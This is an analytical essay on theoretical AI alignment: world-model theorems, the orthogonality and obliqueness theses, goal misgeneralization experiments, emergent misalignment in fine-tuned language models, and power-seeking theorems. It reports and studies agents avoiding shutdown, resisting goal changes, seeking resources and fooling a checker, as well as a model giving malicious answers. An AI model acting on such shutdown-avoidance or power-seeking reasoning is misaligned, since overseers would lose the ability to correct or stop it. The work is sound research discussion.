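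Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same event. If a regulator sometimes heated the room on cold days and sometimes didn't, with different results, it could make the temperature more predictable by always using the response that led to the more common outcome. If both responses led to the same outcome, choosing between them at random would add needless complexity. The regulator therefore maps each of the system's events to one response, which is the sense in which Conant and Ashby called it a model. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator must build a model, and that the brain must build models of its environment too.

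Conant and Ashby's paper on the good regulator theorem proves less than its title suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth called it perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematical paper, because people who make models usually try to reconstruct a system's variables and structure, and the theorem doesn't require this. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the heater is off. A regulator that always leaves the heater off is perfectly successful, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather, even though it doesn't respond to the weather.

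The theorem's measure of success, entropy, also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. An example in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* is a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. It achieves entropy as low as a thermostat set to a comfortable temperature does. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't show that a regulator must fit its owner's end.

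A reader of that explanation objected that an ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the set-up, because it measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, not the weather outside. Conant and Ashby knew about regulators that respond to errors and considered them inferior, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. As a contrast, they gave the example of a cow, whose skin senses cold air before her blood cools. But a thermostat that lets the temperature fall by half a degree before it turns on the heating is good enough for most people, and it needs no information about how cold it is outside or how thick the walls are.

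Later versions of the theorem are more convincing, partly because they require something different. In Wentworth's version, the regulator must store information before learning which of many tasks it will face, so it must keep whatever any of them might require. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) observes that many artificial systems perform tasks with apparently no model inside them. It shows that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it senses more. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out that the model in this version is part of the observer's interpretation rather than an intrinsic representation in the agent. That makes the result more general, but it leaves open how much an agent must know about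 the world.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a more definite answer in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and it doesn't change over time. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

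The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. They don't assume that the agent plans or that its preferences are consistent.

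They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent that is as good as possible at goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent is half as successful as it could be, the error is still at most 0.1.

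The proof works by inferring probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that works 70 per cent of the time, and we want to find out that number by watching the robot. We give the robot ten pulls and the goal that the lever works either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first move shows which outcome it is aiming for. When *r* is 6, the lever has a 65 per cent chance of working more than 6 times, so a competent robot aims for that. When *r* is 7, the lever has a 62 per cent chance of working at most 7 times, so the robot switches to that outcome. We can infer from this switch that the lever works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More pulls would narrow the range.

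Savage's theorem also lets us attribute probabilities to people based on their choices, but those probabilities may be wildly wrong. Here they have to be roughly correct, because the agent has to succeed. The result also avoids the problem with the cellar, since a robot that made the same move for every goal would fail at many of them.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it shrank at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

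The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct its environment, but not that the agent consults a model when deciding what to do. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the assumptions as well as a planner would. The proof also requires the agent to see the whole state of the environment, which no traveller can do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the environment.

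One agent can be good at every goal up to a certain depth, even though no search method is better than any other across all goals. These results are compatible because Richens and colleagues tell the agent its goal and keep the environment fixed. Even if someone chose the states it has to reach at random, the agent would know which states they were and could use what it had learned about getting there. In the no free lunch theorem, a searcher with a random goal has to discover what counts as success by trying one point after another.

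The recovered model contains no goal. It says how often the lever works, which is equally useful to a robot that wants it to work and one that wants it to fail. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can support good decisions about any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. (It doesn't follow that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis claims, since the theorem concerns agents that already accept whatever goal they receive.)

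An agent with a narrower range of goals may need to know much less. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action while revealing nothing about how likely its actions are to work, because it needs to know only which action is best for each goal. Even agents with goals that take more steps can remain ignorant of very rare events. A ferry captain who has crossed the same strait all her life may do it excellently but know little about the rest of the coast. To take passengers to any harbours they chose, in any order, she would need to know the tides and rocks along the whole coast, and that knowledge would be the same whichever harbour they chose first.

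## Whether any goal can be joined to any level of competence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It concerns the goals an agent has as its own final ends, and not just its ability to serve other people's goals, as a captain who knows the whole coast can take her passengers to whichever harbour they name. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with each point representing a possible agent. One such agent is a highly intelligent machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

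By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is therefore about how well an agent finds means, not how sensible its ends are. Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be highly skilled at pursuing his ends, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Macleod, who denied that an efficient strategy is rational when its end isn't, could also accept the thesis.

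A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then do it. Followers of Hume reply that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if they are wrong, since an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan flawlessly while lacking whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires. But very good planning might require that faculty too. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference on AI safety, replies that an agent could predict very accurately what people will say about right and wrong without being moved by it. Confidence tricksters already do something like this when they use their knowledge of what their victims consider honourable to deceive them.

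Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible, easy and likely

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims. A program that plays noughts and crosses can help separate them. The program searches every continuation and scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the programmer swaps the scores for winning and losing, the same program plays to lose, and is just as good at it. So a skilled player that aims to lose is possible. It is also no harder to write than the ordinary kind. But hardly anyone would want it, so someone who downloads a noughts-and-crosses program can be fairly sure it plays to win.

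Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible. He adds in a footnote that it might be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal.

Arbital also states a strong form, that a goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve it. Some goals are impossible for anyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they wouldn't forget to eat while they did it. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, and its mind wouldn't have to be twisted or defective.

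Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, puts this in terms of the length of the computer code an agent would need:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant.

If the strong form is right, a designer can write the two parts separately and join them at a small fixed cost.

The last claim is a forecast that the ways people actually develop intelligent machines will tend to produce capable agents with arbitrary goals, and that these goals will last as the agents improve. It doesn't follow from either of the other claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion to the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Two things can be correlated even though every combination of them is possible. For example, jockeys tend to be short, but a few are tall.

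### Armstrong's case

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) defended a slightly narrower thesis. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being an idiot, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. Armstrong argued that highly intelligent agents could exist with any other goal, that people could build such agents at the human level if they could build human-level machines at all, and that the same holds for machines far above that level.

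Armstrong began with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which he said would pursue whatever goal someone plugged into it. A reader pointed out that AIXI can only maximise a reward that reaches it through its senses, so nobody can simply tell it to fill the world with diamonds. He accepted the correction. Arbital, which describes the same limitation in a scaled-down version of AIXI, adds that the thesis requires only that some design exist for each goal, not that one design suit every goal.

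Armstrong then imagined that a being with AIXI's resources and some goal *G* tries to design a machine that could run in our world and pursue *G*. If the being succeeded, such a machine could exist. So anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have the goal *G* must think that this being would fail. They must also think that a human society would fail even if it worked on the problem for a million years, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such a machine.

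Armstrong conceded that these claims, extraordinary as they sound, all follow from the single belief that no efficient algorithm has the goal *G*. Listing them shows how strong a claim that belief is, but doesn't give separate evidence against it. The argument works mainly as a challenge to name the goal and explain what is wrong with it.

For human-level machines, Armstrong pointed to the variety of human beings, who include saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and "instinctive accountants". A machine modelled on a person could presumably have that person's goals. The range is even wider if we include what people do as a means to something else. A man with a gun to his head will file papers or put sharks into tanks with all his usual intelligence. Armstrong suggested building a similar threat into the machine. One part would check progress towards *G* and threaten to erase the other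 part, whose overriding goal would be to survive.

This machine would work hard for *G*, but *G* wouldn't quite be its final end. The part that does the thinking wants to survive, as MacIntyre's child wanted sweets, and has just as good a reason to cheat if it can fool the checker. Armstrong replied that if the threatened part were anything like a human being, it would soon come to share the goal. That may be true of some employees and some hostages, but applying it to machines is a guess. He also made a simpler suggestion, which was to take a dedicated charity worker's mind and replace "saving lives" with "making paperclips". This would give the agent the right final end, if anyone knew how to do it.

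Armstrong distinguished two ways of denying the thesis for superhuman machines. The first, which he called incompleteness, is that there are some goals no superintelligence designed by people could have. The second, convergence, is that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. He thought convergence very unlikely, because designers who wanted *G* would do everything they could to stop their machine from drifting towards something else. He admitted that this argument has less force against incompleteness.

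His best argument concerns an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A planner of ordinary intelligence with the goal *G* could ask the oracle about each of its possible actions and choose the best. Together they would amount to a superhuman agent with the goal *G*. The planner would still have to think of a drug before it could ask whether that drug would cure a disease, but it could ask the oracle which drug a brilliant chemist would propose after ten years of work. So anyone who accepts that oracles are possible would find it hard to deny that their knowledge could serve almost any goal.

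One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a mind might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every such mind to the same goal. Armstrong asked why this was more plausible than the same claim about mathematical ability. The reader answered that thinking about how to make decisions seems to go with thinking about what to want, at least in the minds we know, and that philosophers dislike arbitrary goals. Another reader replied that an agent with a definite goal has no reason to make it less arbitrary, since that wouldn't help achieve it. This reply seems right about agents whose goals are already definite, but human goals often aren't, as the woman who wanted to comfort her friend discovered.

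### What intrinsic fit would have to show

Someone who thinks means must be intrinsically suited to their ends might say that a mind must also suit its goal, as Aristotle thought each soul must have its own body. How much she has to prove depends on which claim she wants to refute.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Competent agents with almost any achievable goal are possible | A large class of achievable goals that no competent agent could have |
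| A goal adds no difficulty beyond that of finding ways to achieve it | Goals that demand extra machinery, or cost an agent some competence, merely because they are its own |
| Development tends to produce capable agents with arbitrary goals that last | A steady tendency for goals to change in some direction as capability grows |

Causal suitability doesn't threaten the possibility claim. Suppose a wedding guest, a thief and a detective pursuing the thief all need to reach an island. None of them can go by bus, and all three can use the same reasoning to get from the ferry timetable to the nine o'clock boat. The unsuitability of buses limits the plans a good reasoner can choose, whatever her goal, but not the goals she can have.

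A reasoner is also a means, so it too needs properties suited to its ends. A reader of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* objected to the thesis on the grounds that some goals don't fit into a model of the world that is too simple. A machine with no concept of number, for example, couldn't aim to count sand. This is true, but it rules out combining a demanding goal with a poor mind, an exception Bostrom had already allowed for. The thesis is interesting because of what it implies about very capable minds, which have more than enough concepts.

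If reasoning had exclusive fit, the possibility claim would be false, because a mind good at finding means to one end would be useless for others. The captain is a counterexample to exclusive fit in reasoning, and so is anyone who has changed careers.

A few goals are real exceptions because, unlike most goals, they include a condition on how the agent thinks. One example on Arbital is the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. A person who wants to be surprised by her birthday party also has such a goal, because planning the party herself would defeat it. In these cases, thinking in a certain way is a constitutive means to the goal, as playing the notes is to playing a sonata.

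It is easier to argue that some goals take more resources to pursue than others. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality would take a prohibitive amount of resources, because a system that repeatedly meets the same patterns can save effort by specialising in them. It bases this argument on the no free lunch theorems and concludes that completely separating goals from competence is one end of a trade-off, not the normal case.

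Chess programs, for example, can't search a whole game, so they need some way of judging unfinished positions, such as counting the queen as worth nine pawns. If a programmer reversed all these judgments to make a program lose, it would give away its queen and then be too weak to force the opponent to checkmate it. A program good at losing would need a different way of judging positions.

Suppose that the search part of the program takes 100 days to write and a good set of judgments takes 30. A program that plays to win then takes 130 days, and so does one that plays to lose. Converting one into the other takes 30 days, compared with a minute in noughts and crosses. This counts against the view that intelligence can be given a new goal without extra work. But it doesn't refute the strong form, because working out how to lose at chess is part of the difficulty of losing at chess. To refute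 it, someone would have to show that a program that plays to lose is harder to make than an equally skilled program that plays to win, after allowing for how hard each task is.

### The end of the rainbow

Taylor objects that an agent's goal and its knowledge aren't separate parts. She rejects both the strong form of the thesis and the opposite view, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

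Her most persuasive argument starts from the fact that an agent has to express its goal in concepts, and that learning changes those concepts. Suppose a child wants to go to the end of the rainbow, then learns some optics and finds out that a rainbow has no end to go to. She might now want to see rainbows from an aeroplane, visit the village where the rainbow seemed to come down, or become a physicist. Her old goal doesn't determine which of these should replace it. What she wants next depends partly on what she has learned and partly on the rest of her character.

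Some goals are less vulnerable to this problem. A metallurgist knows far more than a child about what a paperclip is, and she can still recognize one. But Taylor thinks that paperclips become a less natural thing to care about as an agent's picture of the world gets closer to fundamental physics. The agent would need to translate its new concepts back into the old ones, and Taylor, who has worked on this problem, finds the known ways of constructing such a translation unsatisfying.

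A defender of the possibility claim can answer that a designer who already knew the physics could write the goal in the right concepts from the start. The goal of reaching the end of the rainbow isn't a counterexample either, because nobody could reach it, just as nobody could make the number of apples both even and odd. So the argument counts mainly against the other two claims. If an agent has to learn, as every agent so far has, its designer must do the extra work of planning for what happens to the goal when the agent's concepts change.

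Taylor's next argument is about coherence. Maximising expected utility exactly takes far too much calculation for any real agent in a complicated world. A simple agent's values can only fall short of that ideal, while a very intelligent agent will tend to remove its inconsistencies, since other people could exploit them to take its money. Maurice, with his circular preferences about Rome and the mountains, might become more consistent if he became cleverer. That would change his values only to a limited extent, because there are many consistent ways to rank his three options, and consistency doesn't favour Rome over staying at home.

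She also argues that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine which part of it comes from beliefs and which from values. The traveller who dislikes flying gives the ferry an expected utility of 0.9 and the plane 0.85, because she thinks there is a 0.9 chance of a calm sea. Suppose a second traveller puts that chance at only 0.5, but values every outcome in calm weather 1.8 times as much as the first traveller does and every outcome in a storm 0.2 times as much. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 for the ferry and 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.85 for the plane. The two women will agree about every journey, although they have different beliefs and different values.

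Taylor infers that learning probably changes values, since it obviously changes beliefs. She considers this weaker than her point about coherence, and it does seem weak. The calculation shows that an observer may be unable to tell the two women apart, but not that either will want something different after reading the forecast.

Taylor applies the same idea to the aliens who pay for paperclips. The story makes paperclips attractive by giving people an odd belief, but people revise such beliefs as they learn more about the aliens. This is true of the people in the story, though the two sides disagree about whether an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would go through a similar revision.

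Finally, Taylor observes that some surprising views about value, such as the view that most people are much too cautious when they bet, are more common among people who have thought about them for a long time. Thinking may have changed their values, but people who already find such views attractive may also be more likely to keep thinking about them.

Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 would be complete independence, though she admits that it isn't clear what question this answers. Wei Dai, commenting on *The Obliqueness Thesis*, pointed out that if superintelligent agents can still end up with different values, and people could share only some of those values, it matters as much as ever which agents people build.

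### Goals with a running cost

The philosopher Nick Land holds that goals change in a definite direction. He rejects orthogonality, which he describes as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence" (quoted in Pollack, *Of Machines and Monkeys*). Some aims, such as surviving, gaining resources and becoming more capable, are useful to agents with very different goals, and most writers treat them as means. Land thinks they are the only final ends advanced intelligence will have, and that the greatest of them is intelligence itself.

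The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026), in the post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, concedes that a brilliant maker of paperclips is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But the post argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake have an advantage over those with a narrow goal left over from their training. On this account, an agent devoted to paperclips must keep translating between its growing knowledge of physics and its old idea of a piece of bent wire. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. An agent that wanted only to become more intelligent would not have to do either.

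A small burden can matter a great deal if it never stops. Suppose two agents start out the same size, and in each period the one with the foreign goal grows to 99 per cent of the size it would have reached without the burden. After 100 periods it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its rival's size. After 500 periods it is less than 1 per cent. If the burden had applied only in the first period, the agent would still be 99 per cent of its rival's size.

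Arbital replies to such arguments that an agent can do science for the sake of any goal, so long as it understands that knowledge will be useful later. If an outsider can see that a little curiosity about electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a competent paperclip maker can see it too. The post grants that such an agent could do science and gather resources in the meantime, but says this leaves open whether its goal would survive a long competition.

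The reply can go further than the post allows. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible at the end of time has no reason to make any now. It can spend centuries doing exactly what a rival that wants more intelligence does, and consult its own goal only when that goal calls for something different. The goal may then put it at almost no ongoing disadvantage. The rival also has to reinterpret its goal. "Intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip", and as the rival's concepts change, it will have to keep deciding what counts as intelligence.

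*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a related objection, that the separation of facts from values is a good argument about an agent's final goal but a poor one about how the agent will pursue it. An agent that depends on other people may have to keep its promises. Arbital's reply applies here too, since an agent can be nice for as long as being nice serves its final goal. But how long that lasts matters a great deal to anyone dealing with the agent.

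Selection could also stop if one agent with a narrow goal grew fast enough to disarm all its competitors. It could then lose 1 per cent of its growth in every period without being overtaken. The post calls this possibility "the real crux" and doesn't rule it out, but answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't foresee. That is a good reason for the winner to stay intelligent, but not to value intelligence for its own sake, because a winner that stayed intelligent only to protect its paperclips would meet all these needs.

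One reader doubted that competition favours intelligence as such, pointing out that ants are very successful because they are well tuned to their surroundings. The reader added that simple programs that copied themselves using few resources and changed quickly might outdo a few very clever ones. The post's author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Both points seem fair. Thinking uses energy and time, so selection should favour it only as long as its benefits outweigh what it uses, which depends on the environment.

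The post also uses human beings as evidence. Evolution equipped people to find food and mates, and they went on to build the Large Hadron Collider. If a little intelligence could stretch those drives so far, the author argues, there is little reason to expect a much greater intelligence to keep a tiny, fixed goal. This is a good reason to doubt that goals learned by trial and error stay exactly as they were. It is weaker evidence that they change in the direction Land proposes, because people's interests have spread to chess, religion, gardening and animal welfare, and people who become cleverer usually still care about food.

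### Goals and skills in trained networks

The post names some findings that would count against it, such as capable systems keeping their original targets through large changes in their concepts. Existing experiments test the more modest claim that a network's skill can survive when its goal turns out to be wrong or when somebody changes it.

After Lauro Langosco and colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2022, their CoinRun system became the standard example of goal misgeneralization. It ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was, yet still jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before. In another of their games, the system earned a reward for opening chests, each of which took one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the experimenters supplied more keys than chests, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to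 treat a means as an end, but could still get around the maze as well as before.

Rohin Shah and colleagues reported a similar case the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as closely and collected penalties.

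In all these cases, the systems moved about competently but pursued a goal that the designers hadn't intended. The goals they learned weren't arbitrary, since running to the right, gathering keys and following the leader had all led to reward during training. The experiments support the view that training can produce a skilled agent with an unintended goal, but not that all goals are equally likely.

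In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a neural network that moves a mouse through a maze to some cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network seemed to have more than one goal, depending on the circumstances. The researchers found eleven channels in one layer that tracked the cheese's location. By changing a single number in one of these channels, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose, and it still found its way through the maze.

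This experiment comes closest to changing a goal while leaving the skill alone, but it worked only in part. The network stored the cheese's position in several places, and it was much harder to send the mouse to some squares than to others. The goals were also very simple. A new position in the maze is expressed in the same concepts as the old one, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a goal whose concepts had changed, which is the case that interests Taylor.

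Later work on language models complicates the picture. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that machines should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

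So the model's apparent values changed because of what the examples implied about the writer's purpose, not because the model learned to write bad code. If goals and skills were separate parts of the model, we would expect training on code to affect only how it writes code. The result fits better with Taylor's view that goals and skills are mixed together, at least in systems that learn from human writing, in which malice about one thing tends to go with malice about others.

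In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared the internal activity of such models before and after the harmful training. They found a pattern, which they associated with a "toxic persona", that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the earlier behaviour. What a model says about enslaving people is only indirect evidence of what it would work towards over a long period. But it seems that someone can change a language model's apparent values with little training and without teaching it everything else again, though she can't count on the change staying confined to the behaviour she targeted.

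## Why very different ends share means

The wedding guest, the thief and the detective want different things on the island, but each of them needs the fare. Each also has to survive the crossing and still have the same goal on arrival. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to use many of the same means. It is roughly the opposite of exclusive fit, since these means are useful for most ends rather than specific to one.

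### Bostrom's list

Bostrom paired this claim with the orthogonality thesis. If a machine could have almost any final goal, we can't predict what it will do by asking what a person would want, but we may still be able to predict some of the steps it will take toward its goal. He called a means convergent if having it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar list in 2008 and called the items "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because people can have good reason to do something, such as fill in a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

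His first item is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. But a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any one computer.

The second is keeping one's final goals. An agent that wants paperclips today will probably make fewer of them if it wants staples next year, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom allowed several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might drop part of a complicated goal that takes up more storage than it is worth. People who decide to have a child often expect to value the child in a way they don't yet.

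Self-improvement comes next, because an agent that reasons better will choose better means. But intelligence uses resources, and some agents can do without it. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

The last two items, better technology and more resources, help an agent do whatever it wants. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for extra resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. It would keep checking only if this used up nothing it cared about, so even a slight preference for saving electricity would soon make it stop.

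### One town or three

A traveller can take a coach to one town, or a train to a junction from which she can go on to any of three others. She cares only about which town she ends up staying in. Someone who knows nothing about her tastes might suppose that her utilities for the four towns are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each town then has a 1/4 chance of being her favourite, so the train is the better choice with probability 3/4.

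We can get the same answer without probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign four different utilities to four towns. The coach's town gets the highest utility in 6 of them, and one of the other three towns gets it in the remaining 18. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems by counting in this way. Roughly, suppose that everything an agent could go on to do after action A has a counterpart among the things it could do after action B. Then, under certain further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour B, the action with more possibilities, as favour A.

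They also defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state *s* onwards, and the discount rate γ is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If the traveller's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coach's town has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three such draws.

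A machine switched off for good stays in that one state, while a running machine can usually still reach many different lasting states. Turner and colleagues concluded that under most reward functions, an agent maximizing its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions likewise make it best to dodge the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

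This works only if the agent looks ahead. A traveller who cares only about her next stop compares the coach's town with the junction, and is equally likely to prefer either. The theorems also apply only to agents that choose perfectly in environments with finitely many states.

Even for an agent that looks ahead, the action that leads to more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is best with a probability of only 1/3. Seeking power can take an agent out of its way. A person can reach far more places from the central station than from the end of her street, but going to the station on her way to buy bread would waste an hour.

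A more serious difficulty is that the count depends on what we treat as a single outcome. Suppose the coach's town has four districts, and the traveller's utilities for them are independent. The train now leads to three of seven possible final states, so it is best with probability 3/7, even though neither journey has changed.

A defender could reply that districts of one town are usually alike, so someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the others. That seems reasonable, and a running machine probably differs from a dead one much more than dead ones differ from each other. But the argument then depends on a judgment about what agents are likely to care about, as well as on counting. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice.

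### Choosing badly

The counting argument applies to the traveller even if she chooses badly. If she went to the town she liked least, she would still take the train in 18 of the 24 cases. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, generalised the earlier theorems to cover choosers like this.

The theorem applies to any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a utility function or the reward function used to train a system, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. For two sets of outcomes *A* and *B*, the procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* in *n* ways if every setting that makes *A* more likely than *B* has *n* permitted rearrangements that make *B* more likely than *A*, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. If the procedure is retargetable in this sense, then among all the rearrangements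 of any one setting, at least *n* times as many make *B* more likely than *A* as make *A* more likely than *B*.

For the traveller, *A* is the town the coach goes to and *B* is the other three. If the coach's town is her favourite, swapping its utility with that of any other town makes her take the train instead. So *n* is 3, and the 6 assignments of utilities that favour the coach yield 18 that favour the train.

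A procedure that picks one of the four towns at random also favours the train, so convergence doesn't require rationality or any special match between the train and the towns it leads to. The chooser does have to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can change where it goes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a traveller who takes the coach regardless of what she wants.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts in a room with a key, and there is a sword a few rooms away. Suppose a training method can explore as far as the sword, and it produces a player that stays in the first room because the key earns more. If we swap the two rewards, the method will produce a player that leaves. DQN, an older method, explores too poorly to get out of the first room under any such reward, so we can't retarget it this way.

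"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" speculates that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train a system for many different tasks. This is plausible, but whether such a system has reason to seek power also depends on the tasks. A household robot might be retargetable among a thousand chores, none of which needs more than an hour's electricity. Its owner could change its goal every day without giving it much reason to seek power.

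It also matters whether an agent values actions or their results. In another example, the player has five possible first moves, and all except going down the ladder are fatal. Most settings that assign values to the moves themselves favour one of the four fatal moves, while most that assign values to where the player ends up later favour going down the ladder. An agent that valued the moves themselves would be less worrying, but also less useful.

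### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his ends, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

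To find out what an agent would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A world *W* is a complete way things might go, including what Sia does, and *D*(*W*) is how well it satisfies her desires. He makes three main assumptions. First, the expected value of *D*(*W*) is the same for every world. Second, *D*(*W*) is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, learning how well some worlds satisfy her desires gives us no information about how well others do.

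It follows that in a one-off choice, Sia is as likely to prefer any act to any other as the reverse. With three or more acts, though, they needn't all be equally likely to be her favourite. Suppose one act certainly leads to a particular world, while another could lead to any of a hundred. The second act's expected utility is an average over all hundred worlds, so very good and very bad ones tend to cancel out. It will seldom be the best act on the list, or the worst. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to

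√(Σ *P*(*W* | *A*)²),

where *P*(*W* | *A*) is the probability of world *W* if she does *A*. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that is equally likely to lead to either of two worlds. So Sia has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. It can be slight. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

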